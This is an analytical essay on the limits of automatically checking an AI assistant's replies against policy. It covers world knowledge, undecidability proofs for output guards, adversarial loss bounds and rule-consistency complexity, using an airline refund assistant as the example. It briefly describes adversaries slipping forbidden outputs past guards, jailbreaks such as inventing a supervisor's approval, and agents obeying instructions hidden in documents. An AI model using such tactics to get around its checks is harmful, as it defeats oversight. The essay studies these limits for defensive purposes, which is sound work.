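| (b) The same rule, covering the message as well | "We will pay you $500 if the answer to Q is yes, and $100 if it is no." | Yes |
| (c) The reply does not contradict the policy | "You may claim after travelling if the answer to Q is yes, and not otherwise." | Yes |
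| (d) The reply does not mislead | "The answer to Q is yes." | Yes, if the passenger would rely on it |

The two rows for (b) differ only in where the assistant may make an offer. If the airline lets it discuss money in the message, the rule can encode any question.

One can fairly object that no sensible assistant would write such replies, and that staff would reject a refund that depended on a chess problem, whatever the solution. The airline could therefore replace (c) with a stricter rule that allows a reply to contain only conditions that appear in the policy. This rule would block the artificial replies with almost no inconvenience to passengers, but it would not catch the Denver reply, which imposes no strange condition and depends on an ordinary fact about connecting flights.

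Rule (d) is harder to repair in this way because its encoding isn't contrived. A false statement about visas or bank transfers can mislead a passenger who relies on it, so a checker for (d) has to determine whether whatever the assistant asserts is true. The airline can make this easier by limiting the topics the assistant may discuss, which makes the domain slightly less open.

### When checking is easier than producing

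Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which may seem to conflict with the reduction. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle can take many attempts, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. The rule is always the same, and applying it requires no information beyond the grid.

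An assignment that satisfies a logical formula is just as easy to check, and complexity theorists call this kind of extra material a certificate. A "Yes" on its own has no certificate, and for many questions in ordinary language nobody knows what one would look like. The airline could require something close to a certificate by making the assistant quote, beside each promise, the policy sentence that allows it. The checker would then compare two sentences instead of searching the whole policy. But comparing them still requires understanding both, and Bar-Hillel's problem can arise with only two sentences.

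Recent work on translation shows how much a specific hint can help a checker. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most leading systems failed to translate properly. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate and two leading language models put it into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold a men's record. The sentence's contributor also wrote a rule that the Czech term should not imply that the nurses are women. A model given this rule only has to check for a feminine word, whereas a model without it has to infer from "men's" that the nurses are male, and may fail for the same reason the translation system did.

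On the benchmark's evaluation set, the strongest system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules on about 42% of examples. Contributors chose sentences that break such systems, so this is not its ordinary success rate. When six models graded overall quality without seeing the rules, all six gave Gemini's translations a higher average score than the human ones. But people fluent in both languages, grading a sample, preferred the human translations with or without the rules.

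The difficulty is that someone has to write the rules. When Zouhar and colleagues showed models the human-written rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, though some of the rules nearly gave away the answer. When the models first wrote their own rules, the pass rate reached only 13.0%, because they seldom found the traps in the text without help.

After the ruling against Air Canada, an airline could similarly add a rule against telling passengers that they can apply for a reduced fare after travelling. A simple checker could apply this rule fairly reliably. But the rule is much narrower than (c), and the airline would write it only after someone had noticed the mistake.

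### Rare sentences and ordinary ones

The reduction concerns a checker that is never wrong. A more limited checker may rarely be wrong on the replies an assistant actually writes, because most of them may not depend on outside knowledge. Bar-Hillel acknowledged an equivalent gap in his argument about translation. He said he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and granted that a whole scientific article might contain none. He concluded only that, as long as such sentences occur sometimes, a translation service that promises the quality of a qualified translator needs a person to correct the output.

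Suppose one refund reply in 2,000 depends on a fact outside the policy, and the airline sends 1,000 replies a day. A checker without outside knowledge would receive such a reply every two days on average. The airline might accept that risk if a mistake costs it a few hundred dollars, but a hospital probably would not accept it for an assistant that gives advice on doses.

Bar-Hillel also warned against reading too much into early success. Each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence may have several English renderings, which gives tens of thousands of combinations. If a program leaves only four ambiguous words with three renderings each, about eighty combinations remain, and the task looks almost finished. Bar-Hillel called this impression the "80% fallacy", a phrase borrowed from earlier researchers, and expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the rest.

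A related warning concerned specialised glossaries. If a Russian word nearly always has one meaning in chemistry papers, a program that always uses this meaning will nearly always be right. When the word means something else, the program will produce a sensible but wrong English sentence, and the person correcting the output will have no reason to suspect it. A checker tuned to an airline's usual correspondence could fail in the same way. It might score very well on a sample of typical replies and still accept the reply about Denver, because it looks like the others.

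### What became of Bar-Hillel's prediction

Nobody built the universal encyclopedia, and *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) agrees with Bar-Hillel that a program working from explicit facts would need an impractical number of them, including the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens. Instead, it proposes programs that learn from large amounts of ordinary text. Such a program can learn which words tend to accompany each sense of "pen" without being told how big a pen is.

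For a long time this worked only moderately well. For *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,200 test items, each with a source sentence and two translations that only common sense could tell apart. Neural translation systems preferred the right translation 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later models did far better on a related task. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested whether models could match a French pronoun to a noun in the previous sentence. If the translator has already rendered "river" as the feminine "rivière", "it" must become "la". When instructed to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 64% for an older model built for translation. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the French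 test depends more on grammar and context than on knowledge of the world.

In *You, human*, the translator Michael Farrell (2024) reports trying Bar-Hillel's example in Italian. Google Translate and DeepL rendered "pen" as "recinto", an enclosure, while GPT-4 chose "penna", the writing tool. Farrell nevertheless thinks Bar-Hillel is still right, because machines have only the surrounding words to go on and lack the wider context that people have. As support, he notes that GPT-4 repeatedly failed to recover the English title of *Monty Python's Life of Brian* from its Italian title, *Brian di Nazareth*.

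The two dedicated translation services succeeded while the more general system failed, which is some evidence against the claim that reading the sentence correctly takes general intelligence. But one sentence is weak evidence for either side, especially a famous one that may have appeared in the systems' training text.

The prediction was wrong about translation as a whole. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge human and machine translations of deliberately difficult documents. The human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The sentence about the nurses shows that gaps remain, but they are much smaller than the barrier Bar-Hillel described. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, find that the performance of language models also calls into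 question the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that translation requires a human way of grasping a situation as a whole, at least if one judges by behaviour. An airline choosing a checker can reasonably judge it by behaviour, since what matters is whether its verdicts are right.

Bar-Hillel claimed that correct reading sometimes takes knowledge of the world, and that no program could have or use that knowledge as people do. Later systems disproved the second claim but left the first largely intact. The argument about checkers therefore allows for automatic checking of (c) and (d), but implies that a reliable checker has to be a broadly capable system. Today's language models are broad enough to be serious candidates, and a good one would probably detect that a passenger in Denver has already begun the journey.

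### A capable checker and a proved one

A capable checker usually gives the right verdict, but the evidence for this covers only the texts it has been tested on, and perhaps others like them. A proved checker comes with a theorem that every text it passes is permitted, including texts that nobody has tried.

Alberti, Ganchev and colleagues (2022) encountered this difference in a small domain in *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models*. They gave a language model a set of simple facts, each a relation between two things, and had it write a sentence expressing them. A second model, called a semantic parser, then extracted the facts from the sentence so that a program could compare them with the originals. If the parser never missed a fact, the comparison could guarantee that the sentence added nothing to the originals. The guarantee would hold even if the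 parser sometimes reported facts that were not there, because those errors would only block good sentences. But their parser did miss some facts, so it could let an unwanted claim through.

It also did worse on unfamiliar material. The basic method scored 0.90 on familiar categories and 0.54 on a test in which half the material came from new ones, where a score of 1 means that the extracted facts match the originals perfectly. For unrestricted text, Alberti and colleagues considered it "infeasible with current methods" even to define the facts exactly and find a parser for them. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, and a current one would probably extract the facts more accurately, but higher accuracy would not prove that it never misses a fact.

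The same is true of a language model that checks refund replies. Its verdict on the Denver reply is a judgement, like that of an experienced member of staff, and the airline can trust it as far as similar judgements have proved right. Using a second model may help, but both models can miss the same clue, as three translation systems did with the nurses.

The airline can still prove properties of the software around the checker, such as that it never sends a reply the checker has blocked. That theorem would rule out a class of programming errors, but it wouldn't show that the replies sent follow the refund policy. If the checker passed the Denver reply, the software would send it and the theorem would still be true.

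## Constraints that no algorithm can decide

A checker that knew more about the world would catch more replies like the one about Denver, but for some constraints no amount of knowledge would make it right about every text. Suppose the airline lets its assistant attach a small program that fills in a claim form on the passenger's computer, with the rule that the program must never transmit the passenger's card number. The rule is precise and narrow, but no algorithm can apply it correctly to every possible program.

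Amer and colleagues prove a general theorem about which constraints no algorithm can decide. The mathematics behind it is old, as they acknowledge, and comes from Alan Turing, Kurt Gödel and Henry Gordon Rice. Their main contribution is to specify exactly when that mathematics applies to a language model's output.

### Generators, policies and guards

In their model, a generator is a computable function $G$ that takes a prompt $u$ and a seed $r$ and returns a finite string $G(u, r)$. The seed represents the randomness in a language model's sampling, so one prompt can lead to many replies. A generator is *full* if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed.

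The policy is the set $B$ of forbidden strings. A guard is a checker that takes both the prompt and the output as input. It is a computable function $F(u, w)$ that equals 1 if the guard blocks output $w$ on prompt $u$, and 0 if the guard passes it. "Computable" means that some algorithm always finishes with the right value, however long it takes, so a guard can be a word list, a trained classifier or another language model.

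A guard is *permissive* if it passes every permitted output of $G$, so a guard is exact exactly when it is both sound and permissive. A policy is decidable if some algorithm determines, for every string, whether the string is in $B$.

### An exact guard is a decision procedure

Theorem 1 has two parts, both about a full generator:

- If the policy is decidable, there is an exact guard for it, and otherwise there is none.
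- For an undecidable policy, no guard makes only finitely many mistakes. A sound one blocks an infinite number of permitted outputs, and a permissive one lets through an infinite number of forbidden ones.

Half of the first part is immediate, because if an algorithm decides $B$, the airline can use that algorithm as its guard and ignore the prompt.

For the other half, suppose that $F$ is an exact guard. The following procedure then decides whether any given string $w$ is forbidden:

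1. Go through all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order, running $G$ on each, until one of them produces $w$.
2. Take the prompt $u$ from that pair and compute $F(u, w)$.
3. If the result is 1, $w$ is forbidden, and if it is 0, $w$ is permitted.

The search in step 1 always ends because the generator is full. The search is necessary because an exact guard has to be right only about outputs that $G$ can give to a prompt. If a prompt could never lead to $w$, the guard's verdict on $w$ may be wrong.

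To prove the second part, suppose that $B$ is undecidable but that this procedure gives wrong verdicts for only finitely many strings. We could put those strings in a table with the right verdicts and consult the table before the guard. The combination would decide $B$, which is impossible. This argument works even if nobody knows the right entries, because a correct table would still exist, and so would the algorithm that uses it. The procedure must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. A sound guard never passes a forbidden string, so all its mistakes are permitted strings that it blocks. All of a permissive guard's mistakes are forbidden strings that it passes.

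Randomizing the guard doesn't help. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, any randomized guard is wrong about some output with probability at least one half. The airline also can't automate the search for sound guards. If the policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can decide for every guard, given its code, whether it is sound, although people can prove that particular guards are.

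No exact guard can exist if the generator can produce the texts that appear in a reduction from a known undecidable problem. The generator does not need to be able to produce every possible string, which few real assistants could do.

### Banned phrasings

The theorem's implications for a policy depend on whether that policy is decidable. Amer and colleagues start with lists of banned phrases, then examine policies that depend on progressively more than the words of a text.

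A finite automaton can enforce such a list exactly. It has a fixed number of internal states and reads the text once, one character at a time, so an 800-character reply takes 800 steps. It can also use some context, for example by blocking "guaranteed" unless the next word is "by".

A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets nest correctly to any depth, because that requires counting without a fixed limit, but other standard algorithms can do so for texts of any length. The airline's rule (a), that a reply must be valid JSON, is therefore decidable, meaning that an algorithm can check it exactly for any text the assistant writes.

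### False sentences of arithmetic

The next policy concerns sentences about whole numbers, written using only addition, multiplication, "less than", "the next number after" and logical words such as "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". The policy must forbid every false sentence of this kind and permit every true one, and it may forbid or permit any other text.

Theorem 3 states that no such policy is decidable. If an exact checker existed, a program could run it on every sentence in order of length and print those that passed, giving a complete list of the truths of arithmetic. These truths, taken as axioms, would be consistent and would settle every question the language can express. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no machine can produce such a list.

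A procedure that only had to confirm violations is impossible for the same reason. A sentence is false exactly when its negation is true, so a program that could list all the falsehoods could also list all the truths.

An algorithm can still decide every arithmetic sentence that uses addition but not multiplication, and a program can check any particular calculation by doing it. If a reply gives 10% of $420 as $42, the airline can verify this exactly. Undecidability comes from combining multiplication with claims about all numbers, a combination that rarely appears in refund replies.

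### What a program does when it runs

The card-number rule is connected to the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

Suppose every program has a number, and a program $D$ can take any two numbers $e$ and $n$ and correctly report whether program $e$ stops on input $n$. We could then write a program $R$ that takes a number $n$ and runs $D$ on the pair $(n, n)$. If $D$ reports that program $n$ stops on input $n$, $R$ loops forever. Otherwise, $R$ stops. Since $R$ is a program, it has a number too, say 5,000. When $R$ runs on input 5,000, it loops forever if $D$ reports that it will stop, and stops if $D$ reports that it won't. $D$ is wrong either way, so $D$ cannot exist.

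To apply this to the airline's attachments, take any program $e$ together with its input, and build an attachment that does the following:

1. It runs $e$ step by step inside itself and transmits nothing.
2. If $e$ stops, it transmits the passenger's card number.

The attachment breaks the rule exactly when $e$ halts. A program can build the attachment from $e$, so a checker that was right about every attachment would solve the halting problem.

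Theorem 4 generalises the construction. The *trace* of a program on some input is the sequence of actions it performs, such as writing to a file or sending a message. A policy is *behavioural* if it treats two programs alike whenever they have the same traces on all inputs. Every behavioural policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable.

The proof uses a silent program, which never performs any action. If the policy permits silent programs, as the card-number rule does, we choose a forbidden program $q$ and build a new program that silently runs $e$ and then, if $e$ stops, acts like $q$. The new program is forbidden exactly when $e$ stops. If the policy forbids silent programs, for example by requiring every attachment to display the refund amount, we choose a permitted $q$ instead, and the new program is permitted exactly when $e$ stops.

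This adapts Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues needed a version about actions because a program can transmit a card number and then run forever without returning anything. Earlier papers, including *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), had drawn similar conclusions about AI. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had applied Rice's theorem to model outputs that describe programs, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) had applied it to whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

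The card-number rule is easier to check than arithmetic truth in one respect, because the airline can catch any attachment that breaks the rule by running it for long enough. But an attachment that has transmitted nothing after a million steps may still break the rule at the next one, and no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. An assistant that writes only safe programs must therefore leave out infinitely many safe ones.

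Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without performing the action. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, performed the action at step 1,001. The tests could therefore detect violations, but only those that occurred before the tests ended.

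### What a message leads its reader to do

A text can also cause harm through the person or machine that receives it. Amer and colleagues model a recipient as a function from messages to sequences of actions. They call a recipient *instructable* if a mechanical procedure can turn any program into a message that makes the recipient perform exactly that program's actions. For such a recipient, no algorithm can decide which messages lead to a harmful action. The procedure could turn each attachment described above into a message that makes the recipient do harm exactly when $e$ stops.

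The theorem covers only instructable recipients, which carry out every program without a mistake, have unlimited memory and never give up. People lose count, get bored and refuse. They may be easy to persuade, and AI agents tend to obey instructions hidden in a document, but neither property is the same as being instructable. The theorem therefore does not show that rule (d), against misleading the passenger, is undecidable.

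A more direct argument applies to rule (c), which forbids contradicting the refund policy. The previous section showed how to make a reply's compliance depend on the answer to any yes-or-no question, such as whether a program $p$ printed in the reply eventually stops. If the refund policy rules out claims after travel, then "You may claim after travelling if $p$ eventually stops, and not otherwise" contradicts it exactly when $p$ stops. Rule (c) is therefore undecidable if replies can be of any length and the airline reads them literally. A similar reply works for rule (d), although few passengers would rely on a claim about whether a program stops.

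The stricter version of (c), which allows only conditions in the policy, would remove this problem but still miss the Denver reply. For refund replies, at least, the need for general knowledge is therefore the more serious problem.

### Why greater intelligence does not remove the limit

People can solve AI-complete problems by definition, so we can reasonably expect that a sufficiently capable machine could too. But no algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem. Theorem 1 applies to every guard that a computer can run, including a language model far more capable than any that exists today.

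Intelligence can still help with individual cases. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, considers testers that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when given a program, and whose "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. Turing's proof implies that every tester answers "I don't know" for some program. We can add the right answer for that program, but the improved tester will fail on another, however many times we repeat this. Every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, although for each program there is a tester that answers correctly.

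The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to a statement that a program can test one whole number at a time. Someone could have written an attachment that runs this test and transmits the card number only if it finds a counterexample. For more than a century, nobody could have certified that attachment as safe. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis, so the attachment would never transmit anything, but the proof does not provide a method for deciding all other cases.

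People face the same limit if a computer could in principle reproduce their judgements, however slowly. Theorem 1 does not prove this assumption, since it covers only computable guards. But anyone who rejects it would need some reason to think that people can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, and no one has yet done so for the Goldbach program, which is only a few lines long. An airline that replaced its checker with expert programmers would therefore have no better claim to exactness. If the experts rejected every program they did not fully understand, they would block some safe ones.

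### Infinitely many errors, but how often?

Theorem 1 counts strings without weighting them by probability, and an infinite set of strings can have a very small total probability. For example, the assistant might write the $i$-th possible reply with probability $2^{-i}$, for $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. A checker that is wrong about every reply after the twentieth then makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

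Amer and colleagues show that something similar is possible for every policy and every probability distribution $P$ over outputs. If we list all strings in some order and add up their probabilities one at a time, the running total approaches 1. For any tolerance $\delta > 0$, such as 0.01, the total therefore exceeds $1 - \delta$ after finitely many strings. We call this finite set $U$. The guard passes the permitted members of $U$ and blocks everything else. It is sound, and it blocks a permitted text only if that text lies outside $U$, which happens with probability less than $\delta$.

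The checker from the first section, which passes only fifty staff-approved replies, has this form. If those fifty made up 99% of what the assistant wrote, the checker would seldom block an acceptable reply. But an assistant that writes free prose rarely repeats itself word for word, so $U$ would have to be enormous to cover most of its replies. Someone also has to give the right verdict on each member of $U$, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every finite set. If one could, we could decide whether any text $w$ is permitted by applying the algorithm to the set containing only $w$.

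Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make the same point about false answers from language models. They prove that for some assignment of acceptable answers to prompts, every model answers infinitely many prompts wrongly. They also prove that a suitable training method, given enough correct examples, can bring the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily close to zero. The method in their proof memorises the examples, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. Nobody would build a model that way, and they don't suggest it, but I think they are right that undecidability does not explain why a real model gets ordinary questions wrong.

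Hard programs are not necessarily common, either. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% turned out to be unsafe. Running each program for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures exclude programs that no method in the study could classify as safe or unsafe, and those might include the hardest cases.

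Theorems about the share of hard programs depend heavily on the model of computation. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a fast algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs in one common model, where the machine's tape has an end on the left. The proof relies on a typical random program soon running off that end, so it fails for a tape that is endless in both directions. Valmari proves that for several other models and programming languages, the share of hard programs does not shrink to zero as programs get longer.

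The programs that an airline's assistant actually writes matter more to the airline than any of these proportions. Some users will also try to obtain forbidden outputs, and a low average error doesn't protect against them. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the user is an adversary, $\sigma$ is the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the minimum cost of such an output. If one user in 1,000 is an adversary, half of them succeed and each success costs at least $600, the airline should expect to lose at least 30 cents per conversation, or $300 a day at 1,000 conversations a day. The bound holds even if the rule is decidable, and only a sound guard reduces $\sigma$ to zero against every adversary.

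### Limits on length and running time

Every deployed assistant has a maximum reply length, so it can produce only finitely many replies. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply, since any finite set is decidable by a table that lists each possible reply with the right verdict. Glukhov and colleagues similarly acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which are finite.

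The table exists in a weak sense. If replies can have up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, it needs more than $10^{2000}$ entries. Also, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit $n$ and produce a correct checker for texts up to that length. If one could, we could decide the policy for any string $w$ by producing the checker for the length of $w$ and running it on $w$.

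The Goldbach program would easily fit in a reply of 1,000 characters, so the table contains a correct verdict on it, but nobody knows what that verdict is. A length limit guarantees that an exact checker exists without helping the airline find it.

Limiting how long programs run is more useful. If the airline can calculate from an attachment's text the maximum number of steps it will take, it can run the attachment in isolation for that many steps and see whether it transmits the card number. Restricting the format of attachments helps only if it also limits what they can compute.

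The airline could also stop every attachment after a million steps and forbid only transmissions within that time. This rule distinguishes between programs that perform the same actions at different speeds, so it is not behavioural and Theorem 4 does not apply to it. The Goldbach program complies, whether or not the conjecture is true. The airline could instead use a monitor to watch each action and block the transmission itself, without deciding in advance whether the program complies.

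It is always possible to check in advance what a program will do within a time limit, but the check may take as long as running the program. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program under a limit of $T$ steps must itself spend roughly $T$ steps on some programs.

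## Computational cost when texts and rules are finite

An airline's refund policy has a fixed number of sentences and each reply has a maximum length, so an algorithm can answer many questions about them in finite time, but it may take too long to be useful. Sixty yes-or-no choices have more than $10^{18}$ combinations, and a computer trying ten million a second would need over 3,600 years to check them all.

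Ambiguous rules can produce combinations like these. A policy that rules out refunds "after travel" could mean after the first flight or after the last, and a passenger who stops halfway can get a refund only on the second reading. A policy with 60 terms that each have two meanings has $2^{60}$ readings, many of which may be impossible because the meaning of one term conflicts with that of another.

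### Finding a consistent reading

Young calls the problem of deciding whether such rules fit together "semantic self-verification". An instance of it consists of:

- $n$ ambiguous terms $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, each with two possible senses;
- $m$ constraints on which senses may go together;
- a statement that at least one choice of senses satisfies every constraint.

The problem is to decide whether the statement is true. The statement refers to its own terms, hence the name, but this self-reference does not make the problem harder. The answer depends only on whether a consistent reading exists.

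Young's example is an AI system with three principles. "Be helpful" can mean providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean stating no falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data externally or not recording conversations. Two constraints connect them:

1. If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations, because the system needs the conversation history to respond well.
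2. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests, because a correction may go against what the user asked for.

Five of the eight possible readings satisfy both constraints:

| "Helpful" | "Honest" | "Privacy" | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users request | No falsehoods | No sharing | Yes |
| What users request | No falsehoods | No recording | No, breaks 1 |
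| What users request | Correct misconceptions | No sharing | No, breaks 2 |
| What users request | Correct misconceptions | No recording | No, breaks both |
| Best interests | Either sense | Either sense | Yes (four readings) |

Young proves that the general problem is hard using the translation from 3-SAT described in the first section, which turns variables into terms and clauses into constraints. If the first sense of each term stands for "false" and the second for "true", the clause $x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_3$ becomes the constraint that $t_1$ has its second sense, $t_2$ its first, or $t_3$ its second. This constraint rules out exactly one of the eight ways to read the three terms. A reading satisfies all the constraints exactly when the matching assignment satisfies the formula.

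Checking a given reading is easy. A program goes through the constraints and looks up at most three terms for each, so 200 constraints take at most 600 lookups. The problem is therefore in NP, and because it is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, it is NP-complete.

### What the theorem implies for real rulebooks

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Young's example is far from it. Each of its constraints links only two terms, and fast algorithms exist for every problem of that kind, however many terms it has. This example doesn't need one, because reading "helpful" as "best interests" satisfies both constraints. Hard cases require many overlapping constraints that each link three or more terms.

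They also need many terms. A program that tries every combination of readings, at ten million a second, takes about a tenth of a second for 20 terms and under two minutes for 30. The running time depends on how many terms interact. If 30 terms fall into ten separate groups of three, the program can check each group separately and try only 80 combinations, compared with about a billion if all 30 are connected. Young therefore recommends rulebooks made of modules that overlap as little as possible.

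Young also recommends rules that resemble Horn clauses, which have the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds", with a single conclusion. An airline might write that if a passenger has boarded any flight, the ticket is used, and that if a ticket is used, it is not refundable. A program starts from the known facts and follows each rule to its conclusion, without guessing or backtracking. Both constraints in the example above also fit this form, because the first amounts to "if 'privacy' means no recording, then 'helpful' means best interests".

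Even rules that interact in complicated ways may be practical to check. Modern satisfiability solvers derive a new constraint from each dead end in their search, and they often solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, although some much smaller formulas take them too long to solve.

Young draws a practical test from the theorem: if an AI system interprets complex rules and replies in an acceptable time, it cannot have verified them completely. The test doesn't work for small rulebooks, where trying every reading takes less time than writing the reply. It also doesn't account for checking done in advance. Rules usually stay the same from one reply to the next, so the airline could spend a week looking for a consistent reading before it launched the assistant, and every later reply could use the result immediately. NP-completeness concerns how running time grows as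 rulebooks get larger, and doesn't set a minimum time for any particular rulebook.

Young answers the objection that typical cases may be easy by arguing that safety depends on the worst case, because an adversary will look for it. This would be a strong reply if the adversary wrote the rules, but the airline controls the policy and can keep it simple, even though a passenger can introduce some new ambiguity in a message. Young also suggests that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, may be the hard cases of this problem, but the paper gives no evidence that they are computationally hard. For example, a passenger may fool the assistant by inventing a supervisor's approval, which doesn't pose a difficult logical puzzle.

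Another of Young's comparisons confuses finding a reading with applying one. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites replies according to written principles. One of its instructions asks how a reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and Young likens this to a clause with seven alternatives. But once the reply and the meanings of the seven words are fixed, checking the reply means answering seven questions, without searching through combinations. Each question may still be hard, for the same reasons as rule (d), which forbids misleading the passenger.

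An airline should probably worry more about having several consistent readings that disagree than about having none. The five readings in the example leave the sense of every term open, so one permits the system to record conversations and another forbids it. Young suggests that a system that detects such a conflict should stop or ask a person, and conjectures that deciding whether all consistent readings agree on the important terms is harder than finding a single reading. In practice, a solver for the easier problem can decide this with two calls per term, one to check for a consistent reading with the first sense and one with the second. If both exist, the airline knows that it needs to define that term, but the solver can't determine which definition it should choose.

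### Faster algorithms for 3-SAT

Young's argument about response times relies on the view that NP-hard problems typically take exponential time in the worst case. For satisfiability, this view was called the exponential time hypothesis. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis is wrong. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published one the next day.

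*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. One of Anthropic's internal models discovered the algorithm, and the result is formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Young's translation turns $n$ variables into $n$ terms and works equally well in reverse, so the same algorithm could count the consistent readings of a set of ambiguous rules.

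This changes the theory much more than the practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input.

Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, so neither settles whether P equals NP. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. An airline that wants to know how long its rules take to check will learn more by running a solver on them.

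### Following many rules at once

A program can check a finished text against a dozen simple rules almost instantly, but language models have great trouble writing one that obeys them all. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how quickly their success falls as rules are added.

The study used 36 types of rule that a program can check, such as an exact number of words, a forbidden letter, or sentences whose first words are in alphabetical order. Each of the 4,527 prompts combined a topic with one to twelve rules. One prompt was for a short essay about renewable energy in three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" included. Fifteen models answered the prompts, and programs made all 369,753 checks, so the results don't depend on the judgement of another language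 model.

With a single rule, the models succeeded on 70.7% of prompts on average. With eight rules, they obeyed about 41% of the rules but obeyed all eight on only 5.7% of prompts. With eleven, they obeyed every rule on less than 2% of prompts. The table shows the range among models, and its last column gives the smallest number of rules at which each model obeyed all of them on fewer than half of the prompts.

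| Model | Success with one rule | Share of rules obeyed when given eight | Rules at which complete success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the fifteen models reached that point at three rules or fewer. GPT-5.2 reached it at two rules and GPT-5.5 did better, so newer models may well improve on these results.

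The chance of obeying every rule falls sharply as rules are added, mostly because the probabilities for individual rules multiply. If a model obeys each rule with probability 0.95 and its failures are independent, it obeys a full set of eight rules with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ and a set of twelve with probability 0.54. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Each added rule also made the others slightly harder to follow, reducing the average success rate per rule to about 92% of its previous level.

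Raising the average to the eighth power underestimates the rate of complete success, since $0.41^8$ is less than 0.1% and the observed rate is 5.7%. This is probably because the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard rules, while most of the complete successes come from strong models on easy rules.

This difficulty differs from the one in Young's theorem, where the problem is hard because choices interact, so choosing a sense for one term can rule out a sense of another. Vasileva contrasts the models' decline with satisfiability problems because accumulated errors would produce that decline even if the rules did not interact.

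Young's problem does affect the study's design, because some combinations of rules have no solution. Vasileva's software discarded prompts with known kinds of conflict, such as a forbidden letter that occurs in a required word. With twelve rules, it rejected about 98% of random combinations. A prompt could pass these tests even if no text satisfied all its rules, so a few of the hardest remaining prompts may have been impossible.

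Output limits also lowered some scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at three rules in the main test and at five with a larger output allowance. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked second with four times the output allowance of the other models and tenth with the standard allowance.

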